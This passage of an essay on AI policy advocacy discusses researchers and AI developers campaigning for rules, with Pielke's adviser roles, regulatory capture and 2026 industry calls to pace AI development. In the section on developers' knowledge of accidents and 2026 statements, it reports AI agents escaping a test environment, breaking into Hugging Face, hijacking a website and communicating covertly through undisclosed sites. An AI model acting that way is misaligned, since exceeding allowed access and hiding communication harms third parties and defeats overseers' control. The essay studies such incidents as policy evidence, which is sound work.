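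The speaker could try to avoid choosing among standpoints by including every one that people hold. But then she would have to include a majority that wanted to murder redheads, and few worthwhile policies would satisfy both that majority and the redheads. Rawls excludes such demands by asking what citizens could accept if they treated one another as free and equal, which is plainly a moral standard. Gaus criticised theories as "sectarian" when they appeal to moral truth and their proponents discount the reasoning of people they consider insufficiently enlightened. Yet he too sought a moral order for "free and reasonable people", which requires someone to decide who counts as reasonable.

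Stix and Maas come close to admitting this about their own proposal. They write that in recommending such agreements they implicitly judge AI issues to be urgent and the underlying debates to be intractable, and they accept that others might contest both judgements. They expect most scholars of AI policy to agree. They may be right, but people who think AI needs no new rules are less likely to enter the field.

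The researcher can keep her report neutral by publishing her list of five views and claiming only that people who hold any of them have reason to support licensing. Critics can check that claim. To justify imposing licensing on the libertarian, she would also have to argue that the five views outweigh his or that his objection doesn't count, and the list can't establish either.

### A joint letter that names no risk

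About ten civil society organisations recently made a joint submission to an international consultation on AI. Most had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal for international limits on AI, and they privately took seriously the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" in the submission but named none, not even cyberattacks.

This account comes from the head of a think tank that was invited to sign. His organisation hesitated for two weeks, pressed the others to name the risks, and finally declined and sent its own submission, which named them. He has an interest here, since he thinks advocates should speak more openly about extinction. But he also calls the others' choice a defensible bet by thoughtful people and gives their reasons. They wanted the letter to help them gain access to policymakers, and they worried that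 if it named a risk senior officials doubted, those officials would dismiss the rest of it.

In the letter, these organisations seem to have left out a reason they shared because their readers might not share it. The result resembles the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas describe, except that their two groups set aside reasons on which they differed.

Leaving it out was not a lie, since nobody has to mention every worry in every letter, and the organisations' signatures on the Global Call gave officials some idea of what they cared about. The larger fault is that the letter gave officials so little to assess. An argument from other people's ends has to identify an end and show that the policy serves it. If the organisations had argued that certain limits would prevent cyberattacks, an official who feared cyberattacks could have tested the claim. But each reader can take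 "unacceptable risks" to mean a different danger, and a limit that works against one may do nothing about another.

Suppose an official supports the letter with election fraud in mind, then learns that the signatories were thinking of extinction. She might feel used, even though every sentence in the letter was true. She would also have a practical complaint, because if she had known their concern, she could have told them at the start that her government would not pay for protection against a danger it doubted.

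### An advertising campaign against preemption

A harder case is the draft Great American AI Act, which US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in 2026. It would create a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI and strengthen the government's centre for AI standards. In exchange, it would preempt, or override, many state laws on AI development.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht writes in *The Flood*, an essay on money in American AI politics, that the advertisements focused on preemption and its alleged links to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and did not discuss what the bill would do for safety. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht admits that he liked the draft.

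Leicht infers two reasons for the campaign. The group and its allies believe that public concern and state laws are strengthening their position, so they want to defeat early compromises and wait for a better federal law. They also depend on a broad alliance that includes child safety groups, trade unions and populists, and most of its members would never trade away state laws for narrow rules on AI safety. Leicht doesn't call either choice unreasonable, but he thinks politicians may learn from the campaign that proposing anything new is dangerous.

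These are Leicht's inferences, and the campaigners might describe their reasons differently. They might think that preemption would leave children less safe. If so, they were arguing from an end they shared with their audience, since nearly everyone wants to protect children. A group that sincerely believes a bill would endanger children is entitled to say so, even if it has other objections, and an advertisement has little room for opposing arguments.

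If Leicht is right about the main reason, though, the advertisements left out something that mattered. A voter who knows the group for its work on AI safety will probably take its opposition to mean that the bill is bad for AI safety, but Leicht considers the bill's safety gains real. If the group agreed, and opposed the bill because it expected a better offer later, a voter worried about AI would want to know that, since she might prefer to accept the gains now or might judge the chance of a better law differently. The group could have told her this in one more sentence on its website or in its longer statements, such as "This bill would improve some safety rules, but we think that Congress will pass stronger ones if it fails."

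The links to murders and school shootings raise the simpler question of whether overriding the state laws would make such crimes more likely. Strong feelings about dead children are irrelevant to the answer. A campaigner who argues from other people's ends has to get the facts about means right, because her argument depends entirely on them.

### What the speaker should disclose

One could object that this disclosure doesn't matter, because an argument's quality doesn't depend on who makes it. If licensing would help small developers, it would do so whatever the researcher's motives. The political theorist Judith Shklar even thought that hypocrisy was one of the few vices that strengthen liberal democracy. Neblo (2014) disagrees in *Motive Matters*, arguing that political debate needs more attention to speakers' motives.

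Motives matter most when listeners can't check the argument. A mathematician's motives are irrelevant to her proof, because other mathematicians can check it. But few newspaper readers can check a forecast that licensing will prevent eight accidents, and none can see which forecasts the researcher decided not to publish. They have to decide how far to trust her, and they can't do that without knowing what she wants.

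Suppose she writes in a trade magazine for small developers. She could say, "I want licensing because I fear accidents, and I would want it even if it did nothing for your business. But accidents at large companies frighten your customers too, and licensing would prevent some of them. However, a permit will cost you a larger share of your income than it costs a large company." Her readers would then know that she is arguing from an end she doesn't hold, why she wants licensing herself, and what counts against it by their own standards. The last of these is the easiest to leave out, but a speaker who mentions only the effects that favour her policy hasn't shown people that it serves their ends.

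She may give different audiences different reasons, as long as the facts stay the same. She can talk to insurers about premiums and to parents about children. But she can't tell parents that the agency will refuse many permits and tell developers that it will hardly refuse any. She can check this by imagining that each audience reads the other's article. The reasons there may not interest them, but they shouldn't discover that she misled them.

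It is harder to say how soon she must disclose her own reasons. Rawls faced a similar question about religious arguments. He allowed them in political debate provided that people also gave proper political reasons "in due course", and he thought no rule set in advance could settle the timing. He also thought openness can build trust. In a bitter dispute over public money for church schools, for example, he considered it wise for each side to explain its deeper beliefs, because each had begun to doubt the other's loyalty to the constitution.

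In a first meeting with an official, the researcher could reasonably begin with ordinary accidents and leave extinction for later, even if extinction worries her more. But she should answer truthfully if he asks what worries her most, and if knowing it might change his decision, she should tell him before he commits himself. A petition or poster has no room for this explanation, so she should put her reasons where people who see it can easily find them.

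An argument of this kind can be honest and still be unacceptable. Suppose the researcher learns that some voters dislike foreigners and that licensing would keep many foreign engineers out of the industry. She could write to these voters, say that she finds their dislike repugnant, explain that she wants fewer accidents, and accurately describe how licensing would give them what they want. She would have disclosed everything, but she would still be using prejudice to pass a law. Rawls's use of conjecture guards against this because the speaker is trying to bring people to an arrangement that treats everyone as free and equal. If the researcher uses his method to campaign for a licensing bill, she has to decide for herself which ends she will appeal to.

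## Safety researchers as advisers and as advocates

A researcher who campaigns for a law usually goes on doing research, so legislators who ask her for new forecasts may already have received her petition. People who study policy advice mostly treat advising and campaigning as different jobs, and have tried to work out what someone doing each may claim. If step 5 of the five-step argument were right, doing both would need no special defence, since whatever entitled her to advise legislators would also entitle her to campaign.

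### Pielke's four roles and Jenkins-Smith's three

The American political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four roles for scientists, which he first set out in his book *The Honest Broker*. A pure scientist does research and does not want to engage with policy. Pielke doubts that many exist, because the people who pay for research expect it to be useful. A science arbiter answers decision makers' factual questions, as expert committees often do. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one outcome. An honest broker tries to clarify the options and sometimes adds new ones. Pielke compares this last role to a travel website, which shows customers where they could go and leaves the choice to them.

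Our researcher could take any of these roles with the same forecasts.

| Role | What she could say | What she needs besides her forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | "Inspections reduce accidents," in a journal | Only the standards of inquiry |
| Science arbiter | "Licensing would avert eight accidents," when the legislature asks | A factual question to answer |
| Honest broker | "Licensing is best if averting an accident is worth more than 1.33 billion to you, and liability if it is worth between 0.4 and 1.33 billion" | A judgement about which options and effects to include |
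| Issue advocate | "Pass the licensing bill" | A view of what averting an accident is worth, and of when it is right to bind people who disagree |

Pielke thinks committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. A committee that wrote Carrier's policy packages, each for a different goal, would act as an honest broker.

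A reviewer in American Scientist explains that Pielke's scheme depends partly on two views of democracy, which he names after James Madison and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. On the first view, interest groups compete and scientists join in like everyone else; on the second, experts set out the options so that others can choose. A researcher who thinks she ought to be an honest broker and not an advocate therefore seems to need a value judgment about how democracy should work, even if she makes none about AI accidents.

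In *Professional roles for policy analysts*, Hank Jenkins-Smith (1982) describes three types of analyst who work for public agencies or advise them. Some see themselves as objective technicians above politics, and others as advocates of causes they have chosen themselves. These two types resemble Pielke's science arbiter and issue advocate. The third type, the client's advocate, supports whatever position the employer adopts. Pielke has no separate category for this type because he classifies experts by whether they narrow the choice of policies, regardless of whose ends they serve.

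The client's advocate comes closest to fitting step 5. She campaigns for licensing because the legislature wants it, and would campaign for liability if the legislature changed its mind. Like a government press officer, she can defend this by saying that she took the job and that the legislature is entitled to set policy, but neither reason comes from comparing regimes. She can honestly claim only to be giving her employer's best case. A safety researcher at a university or a charity usually has no such employer, so if she campaigns, she is an issue advocate.

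Real analysts don't fit neatly into these types. Durning and Osuna (1994), in *Policy analysts' roles and value orientations*, asked 38 analysts and researchers in three US states to sort statements about their work and values. They found five types, whose views overlapped considerably. The group was too small to show how common each type is, but the overlap suggests that many analysts would struggle to say which role they are in.

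### Advocacy presented as science

Pielke (2007) adds a fifth category, the stealth issue advocate, who claims to be a pure scientist or a science arbiter while using scientific authority to promote a policy. He calls open advocacy a noble role in any democracy, but fears that if scientists simply line up behind existing political positions, politics will overshadow their science.

An honest researcher who accepts the five-step argument can become a stealth advocate without realizing it. Suppose she writes, "My research shows that the country should license AI developers." Given the researcher's own forecasts, a reader who would pay 1 billion dollars to avert an accident should prefer liability, but she implies that scientific findings rule out that preference.

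Pielke seems to allow that someone can become a stealth advocate through carelessness. He defines stealth advocates as people who *seek* to hide what they are doing, but he also warns that experts who call themselves "science communicators" without thinking about their role are likely to end up as stealth advocates. This could happen to a researcher who believes her campaign is value-free, since she has little reason to be careful.

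It can be hard to say where open advocacy ends. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Pielke accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, of sneaking assumptions into its analysis. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), gives as its example of an issue advocate James Hansen, a climate scientist who says that solving the climate crisis requires nuclear energy. Hansen is clearly recommending something, but "requires" implies that the crisis can't be solved without nuclear energy, and whether that is true depends on which alternatives he counts as practically possible. Someone who thinks wind and solar power are worth paying much more for electricity may count more alternatives than he does.

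The opposite mistake is to hear a recommendation where an adviser gave none. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, the political philosopher Rob Reich (2025) describes working at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 2025. The institute was meant to test companies' new models for a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to inform policymakers without making rules itself. Reich thinks companies liked the arrangement partly because they could say they weren't grading their own homework. He worried that people would take the tests as a safety certification, and says the staff were "always at pains" to deny that they certified anything. A science arbiter can't stop a company from using her answer in its advertising, but she can say beforehand what the answer doesn't cover.

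### Wearing two hats

Researchers who want to campaign often hear that they should keep two roles separate, analysing as scientists and advocating as citizens. Weber gave professors similar advice, and Mises eventually defended his own advocacy of laissez-faire by drawing this distinction.

This solution gives up step 5. The researcher may campaign as a citizen because citizens are free to promote ends they care about, and she doesn't need a study to have that freedom. So separating the two roles can't show that instrumental analysis alone justifies her campaign, though it might still help her do both jobs honestly.

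Readers can't tell whether she is writing as an adviser or as an advocate. Pielke points out that scientists who join a cause lend it their stature and expertise. When a newspaper prints "professor of computer science" under an article on licensing, readers will probably give more weight to everything in it, including her opinion that averting an accident is worth 2 billion dollars, which she knows no more about than they do. Adding that she was writing as a citizen would help little. She would do better to separate her forecast from her value judgment, for instance by writing, "I forecast that licensing would avert three more accidents than liability, for another 4 billion dollars. I think that is worth it. If you wouldn't pay 1.33 billion to avert an accident, you should disagree with me."

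Reich separates his roles in this way when asked whether Western safety institutes should work with China. He takes one sentence to say that he is giving his own views and not the institute's. Governments could build an international network on democracy and human rights, which would count against including China. Or they could build it on open science and the dangers every country wants to avoid, which would suggest admitting any government that wished to join. He sees good arguments for both, and his listeners can tell that the answer depends on the network's purpose.

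Switching between the roles of adviser and advocate does less to address the researcher's own bias. In an essay published by the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS), an ecologist asks whether ecologists can be both analysts and advocates without damaging their profession's image. The essayist writes that both sides in environmental disputes know ecologists have values and often discount their science for that reason, and admits that personal bias has sometimes influenced scientific inference.

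Such bias affects the researcher's work long before she writes to a newspaper, when she decides what counts as a serious accident and which evidence to trust. If she has spent a year campaigning for licensing, and a new calculation suggests that it would avert only three accidents, she has a strong motive to look for an error. She might not have looked so hard if the answer had been nine. She can reduce this danger by publishing her method before she knows the result and by asking someone who opposes licensing to repeat the work. If the legislature wants an official forecast to settle the dispute, she should probably let somebody else produce it.

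### What three documents do with ends

Real safety researchers have written both kinds of document. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) come close to acting as science arbiters. They had advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and over 100 experts contributed. They write that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations."

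Bengio and colleagues attribute their main goal to the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which wanted institutions to be able to act on AI risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood." That goal isn't enough to choose between licensing and liability, because it leaves open how much a government should give up to reduce a risk of a given size. Bengio and colleagues don't settle this either. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. They leave policymakers to weigh these two possible errors, which is a problem of inductive risk.

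They did have to choose their subject. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2026 edition leaves out to focus on risks from the most advanced AI capabilities. They explain that scientific understanding of these risks is weakest and that other bodies, such as a United Nations panel, deal with the wider effects. Those are good reasons, but a minister who reads only this report will learn more about AI and biological weapons than about biased hiring systems, and may come to think that AI policy is more about the first than the second.

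Some governments state their ends openly in the forewords. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, writes that fair access to computing power and data is essential. He signed the foreword, so readers can tell whose end this is.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recommend policies in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing mainly from the security interests of states. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it sees that the project is about to give the rival overwhelming power. Fear of sabotage should deter states from seeking such power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. They also want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

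They attribute to nations the wish "to secure their survival" and rely on it as an end that needs no defence. The attribution is plausible, and American and Chinese officials could both use the argument about deterrence without sharing any other values. The advice on national strength does not serve a common end in this way, because each state wants strength for itself and one country's lead is another's disadvantage. States' interests can also differ from their citizens', since a dictatorship may want above all to avoid being overthrown by its own people.

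The third document, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is openly advocacy. It was written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which might take decades. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and would have to approve and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also restrict research that could make AI more capable in other ways.

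They assert the goal themselves: "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." They support this by pointing out that governments already take strict precautions in the nuclear industry against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The comparison makes the assertion hard to reject but can't replace it, because governments could also make their policies consistent by relaxing their nuclear rules.

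Readers may still doubt the figure. Scher and colleagues report a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Of those who answered a question about the consequences of AI that outperforms people at every task, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That is alarming, but most respondents put the chance lower. Someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent could agree that 10 per cent is unacceptable and still reject the treaty.

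Scher and colleagues say that bans on research are normally a bad idea, but that the case for the one they propose is "primarily a descriptive statement, not a normative one." They argue that preventing superintelligence requires states to stop the research that leads to it. In Schurz's terms this is a claim about a necessary means, and they give evidence for it. By an estimate they cite, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years, a system that needs 10<sup>24</sup> calculations today would need about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is below the level at which anyone would have to ask permission.

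The claim that a treaty must ban some research is descriptive, but it depends on the demanding goal of delaying superintelligence for decades. If states wanted a delay of only three or four years, limits on computing might be enough, though a sudden advance in algorithms could make them ineffective. The judgement about extinction makes decades of delay seem worth a ban on research. Scher and colleagues list the treaty's drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, some risk of authoritarian abuse and the end of America's technological lead, and say openly that they think it worthwhile. They also point out that people who don't fear an AI takeover might support a halt because of unemployment or misuse.

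Several people move between advice and advocacy of this kind. Hendrycks is listed as an informal reviewer of Bengio and colleagues' report. Scher and colleagues recount that Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a 20 per cent probability of a catastrophic outcome, and readers know him partly for such warnings. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, its chair, but he has ultimate responsibility for it, so the disclaimer alone wouldn't reassure a sceptic. The outside reviewers from governments, companies and universities are better protection, because they can object if his opinions bias how the report presents the evidence.

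### Whether more researchers should become advocates

In 2025, the head of a small group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws argued in a series of online essays that the field had far too many researchers. Using websites and LinkedIn profiles, he counted about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates working on American AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He classified people mostly by job title, left out his own staff of ten, and expected to have made some mistakes.

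He argued mainly that the central problem is a lack of political pressure. Executives who release a dangerous system early keep much of the profit and bear only part of the harm, and another paper explaining this will not change their incentives. He compared the field to a building site with more surveyors than carpenters, where another surveyor adds almost nothing because there is hardly anyone to put up the walls.

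Comparing researchers to surveyors works if everyone knows what to build. Surveyors don't usually find that a house should not be built, whereas governance research can show that a regime would avert three accidents instead of eight. He answered that the field already knows enough to support some modest rules, such as making developers consult an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before they release a billion-dollar model. He wrote that anyone who doubts this should name a specific drawback that might outweigh the benefits. This seems a fair reply to people who say only that the future is uncertain. But it supports only those modest rules, and a researcher studying whether to ban large training runs could reasonably say that her question is still open.

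One reader objected that advocates' focus on the Biden administration was enough to turn many Republicans against measures they had not previously opposed. He replied that advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties, and he criticised the earlier decision to push for an executive order that only one party supported. Another reader suggested that technical research was more promising than lobbying against an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars, because companies would gladly adopt a cheap way of making AI safe. He agreed that technical research was valuable and said he meant only to move people out of governance research.

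Nearly everyone in this exchange wanted to prevent AI catastrophes, so they could argue about means alone. His conclusion that researchers should become advocates is a derived value judgement for people who share that end. It gives no reason to a researcher who studies AI governance because she finds it interesting, or who thinks the danger exaggerated. Nor does it show that the laws would be fair to those who oppose them. (He had an interest in the outcome as well, since most of the field's large donors had refused to fund his group, as he told his readers.)

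He also reported that some organisations worried about catastrophe present themselves as ordinary think tanks with broad interests. He thought this was bad strategy, because politicians who believe it have no special reason to call the organisation about AI, and those who see through it won't trust its advice. Pielke would also object, because the practice hides advocacy.

Both men would probably prefer to have different people advise and advocate, rather than have each person switch between the two. The lobbyist thought part-time advocates got less done per hour because they had little chance to practise. Pielke holds that a healthy system needs people in all four roles, but he sees no shortage of advocates on most highly political issues. The count of 56 included only people who favour some kind of AI governance. It left out the lobbyists who work for AI companies against new rules, so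 it can't show whether AI is an exception.

### What advocacy does to trust

Researchers would have a practical reason to avoid advocacy if it made people stop believing them. In a 2017 study, John Kotcher and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 1,235 American adults to read one of six social media posts by a fictional climate scientist. The posts ranged from a plain report of a finding to a call for a particular policy. Readers found him about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group didn't differ noticeably between the versions.

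This counts against the idea that all advocacy destroys trust. Whether scientists lose trust seems to depend on what they advocate, and someone with Hansen's opinions could lose it by advocating them. But each version had only about 200 readers, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Reading one post by a stranger is also very different from watching a well-known researcher campaign for years.

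In 2025, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues published a much larger survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifty-two per cent of respondents wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking, and only 23 per cent thought that scientists should not actively advocate specific policies. These are opinions about advocacy in general, and someone who supports it might still object when a scientist calls for a law that would close their business.

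Party politics seems more dangerous. In an experiment Floyd Zhang reported in 2023, some of the more than 4,000 American participants learned that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. Trump supporters who learned this trusted *Nature* much less and scientists in general somewhat less, and fewer of them asked to see the journal's articles about Covid-19 vaccines. Biden supporters hardly changed their views. Endorsing a candidate differs from supporting a bill, but the result fits the worry that AI safety could become one party's cause.

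A researcher cannot determine from this evidence whether her campaign is justified. If readers trust her as much as before, she has one less reason to keep quiet, but the libertarian programmer has no new reason to accept licensing. High trust also makes it more important for her to separate her forecasts from her values, because readers who don't discount her opinions may mistake them for research findings.

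There is less evidence about AI researchers. A comparison published in 2025 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they worried about unintended consequences, though their views of AI scientists were less divided by party. The comparison did not cover advocacy, but a simple experiment could. Half the participants would read an AI researcher's forecast of accidents under licensing and under liability, and the other half would read the same forecast followed by "so the country should adopt licensing." The experimenters could then ask both groups whether they trusted her, and ask the second group whether they thought the recommendation was one of her findings.

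## AI developers who advocate rules for their own industry

The association of AI developers opposed the licensing bill. Suppose its largest member now campaigns for the bill, quoting the researcher's forecasts. The company would need permits like other developers, so nobody could accuse it of wanting rules only for others. In that respect its campaign looks fairer than the researcher's, since she builds no AI and so would never need a permit. But the company may also profit from the law.

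Step 5 of the five-step argument still fails when the developer shares the burden of the rules it advocates. A man who likes getting up at five doesn't gain the right to impose it on his neighbours by offering to get up with them. The company's willingness to be licensed gives the libertarian programmer no more reason to accept licensing, and he may wonder what the company expects to gain.

### How a rule can pay the companies it binds

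Suppose a permit costs every developer 50 million dollars a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. The large company can easily afford this. Three startups that each expected to earn 30 million a year can't, and they close. If their customers then bring the large company an extra 80 million in profit, licensing leaves it 30 million better off. (These figures are invented too.)

The American economist George Stigler developed this kind of story into a general theory in 1971, arguing that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, applies his claim to AI. Stigler thought established firms often prefer limits on new competitors to a subsidy, because new firms would enter and share the subsidy. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated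 American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier.

A company might want a rule for this reason, but the rule can still benefit the public. In our example, licensing still averts eight accidents. The calculation should include the loss of the startups as a side effect. If weaker competition costs customers another 1 billion dollars over the decade, licensing costs 7 billion in all. It is then better than liability only for someone who would pay more than about 1.67 billion to avert an accident, up from 1.33 billion.

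### Whether to believe the speaker

An AI developer's financial interest in licensing doesn't weaken its argument for it. As with any campaigner, that interest matters where legislators can't check what the developer says. They can't check evidence from its unreleased models or any comparison of regimes it chose not to publish.

Suppose a listener can't check anything the company says, and starts out thinking it equally likely that licensing is or isn't worth its cost. By Bayes's rule, how far the company's support should persuade her depends on how likely the company was to support licensing in each case.

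| Speaker | Chance of support if licensing is worth its cost | Chance of support if it isn't | Her new estimate that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that profits either way | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Company that profits but fears blame if licensing fails | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Speaker with nothing at stake | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Company that loses money from licensing | 30% | 2% | 94% |

Someone assessing a licensing proposal learns nothing from the support of a company that would have campaigned for licensing whatever its merits, and little from the opposition of developers who would lose money under any licensing law. They should give the most weight to a company's support for a rule that will cost it money. But they have to find out whether it really will, and the company probably knows that better than they do.

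Developers also know more than the public about accidents. In September 2026, Reuters reported that agents run by OpenAI had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication. According to The Business Times' version of the report, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, company officials had known for weeks that agents had hijacked a German website. Anyone forecasting accidents from the public record alone would have missed these cases.

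### The ends that developers named in 2026

OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, both asked for rules on their own industry in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including many from OpenAI and Anthropic, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted to realize AI's potential, and thought that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with the risks.

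These are the signatories' own ends, and an option is easy to agree on. One OpenAI employee who signed said he was not in favour of stopping and would fight a permanent pause. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's escaped agents, while many signatories meant the destruction of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, but thinks the ambiguity was right because it let more people sign.

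Both companies endorsed the statement. Anthropic said society needed tools for pacing AI in order to prepare. OpenAI said, more cautiously, that acceleration might at some point be so great that the world would need to slow down. By one rough count on the first day, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Deseret News (2026) reported that at least a quarter of the signatories signed anonymously.

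OpenAI went further on 9 September, when its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called on Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to require common tests, independent assessments and incident reports from the few companies that build the most capable systems. He named new medicines, stronger infrastructure and economic opportunity as benefits of AI, and described strong safeguards as part of what the country needs for "widespread adoption" of AI and "lasting American leadership". Legislators may well share the goal of leadership, but OpenAI also makes its money from widespread adoption.

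A year earlier, the goal of American leadership had been used to support a different argument. Axios (2025) reported that the top AI companies had moved from begging for regulation to talking about growth and beating China. Their goal stayed much the same, but they recommended a different way to reach it. Lehane attributes OpenAI's change of mind on some state bills to a recent jump in what its models can do. That is a good reason to recommend a different policy, but a company that had noticed a change in public opinion could give the same reason.

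Two of those state bills concern the people who check AI developers. California's SB 813 sets up a process to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. OpenAI endorsed both after they passed the legislature, and the governor signed them the same day. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of the four California bills it now backed. Endorsing SB 813 and AB 1405 placed little burden on OpenAI. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that SB 813 doesn't itself oblige developers to hire an assessor, and that the requirement to use registered auditors starts only in 2029.

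*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeared a few days after OpenAI's statement. Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also feared that people would lose control of AI systems or use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

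Amodei never claims to be neutral about these ends, so he does not need step 4, but he does need other people to share them. He promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Commercial advantage is an end for AI companies, and the American lead is an end for Americans. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's hegemony. A Chinese official could accept every forecast in the essay and still not want to preserve the American lead.

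On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also stop companies from training or using models whose safety hadn't kept up with their abilities.

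### Missing alternatives and burdened rivals

A Townhall column objects that Amodei's September essay omits product liability. The column argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits more easily than startups, whereas the cost of liability grows with what a product does. Our legislators face the same comparison between licensing and liability. If the large company compared licensing only with no new rule, a legislator who would pay 1 billion dollars to avert an accident might vote for licensing without learning that liability suits her better.

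In November, Amodei said that regulation should leave existing liability in place, that complying with AI laws shouldn't protect a company from being sued, and that liability alone isn't enough. Mowshowitz quotes the passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They answer the charge of avoiding the subject, and they also introduce a combination of licensing and liability that our researcher never assessed. To judge it, a legislator would need to know how many accidents licensing would prevent beyond those that liability already prevents, and at what extra cost.

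The charge about rivals is harder to settle. Lehane and Amodei both want to spare small developers, which doesn't fit the simple account of a large company using rules to shut out startups. But Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether revenue-based exemptions free them from compliance costs. The rules may also matter most to companies just behind the leaders. Townhall thinks Meta, whose open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, is the competitor with the most to lose.

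A further difficulty is that an agreement among competitors to slow down looks much like a cartel. Amodei says the government should mediate discussions of such an agreement, or at least enable them, for antitrust reasons. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. Such an agreement could both reduce accidents and raise profits, so evidence of one effect does not settle whether it has the other.

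Critics can have interests too. A startup that calls licensing a cartel may want to avoid the cost of testing, and a politician may have promised voters not to slow the industry. A legislator should check their claims as she checks the large company's.

### Building while asking for limits

The researcher can say that licensing is the best way to get safety without taking a view on how much safety the country should want, because her forecasts don't put anyone at risk. The large company can't claim the same detachment while it is training its next model. It has already decided that the benefits, to itself or to others, justify whatever risk that model creates.

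An AI developer might build AI only for the money and have no opinion about whether the country benefits. Even then, it has put its profits ahead of the risk to other people. An adviser can help a client without valuing the client's goals, but the developer has no client to leave this decision to.

Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. OpenAI takes a similar view. A critic who writes as jeanne-s observes that OpenAI, in its plan for superintelligence, lists dangers from mass unemployment to bioweapons, judges the benefits to be greater, and then asks governments to deal with the disruption.

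A company can coherently build something and campaign for a law to slow it down if it is in what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies gains 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer a law that made them both slow down.

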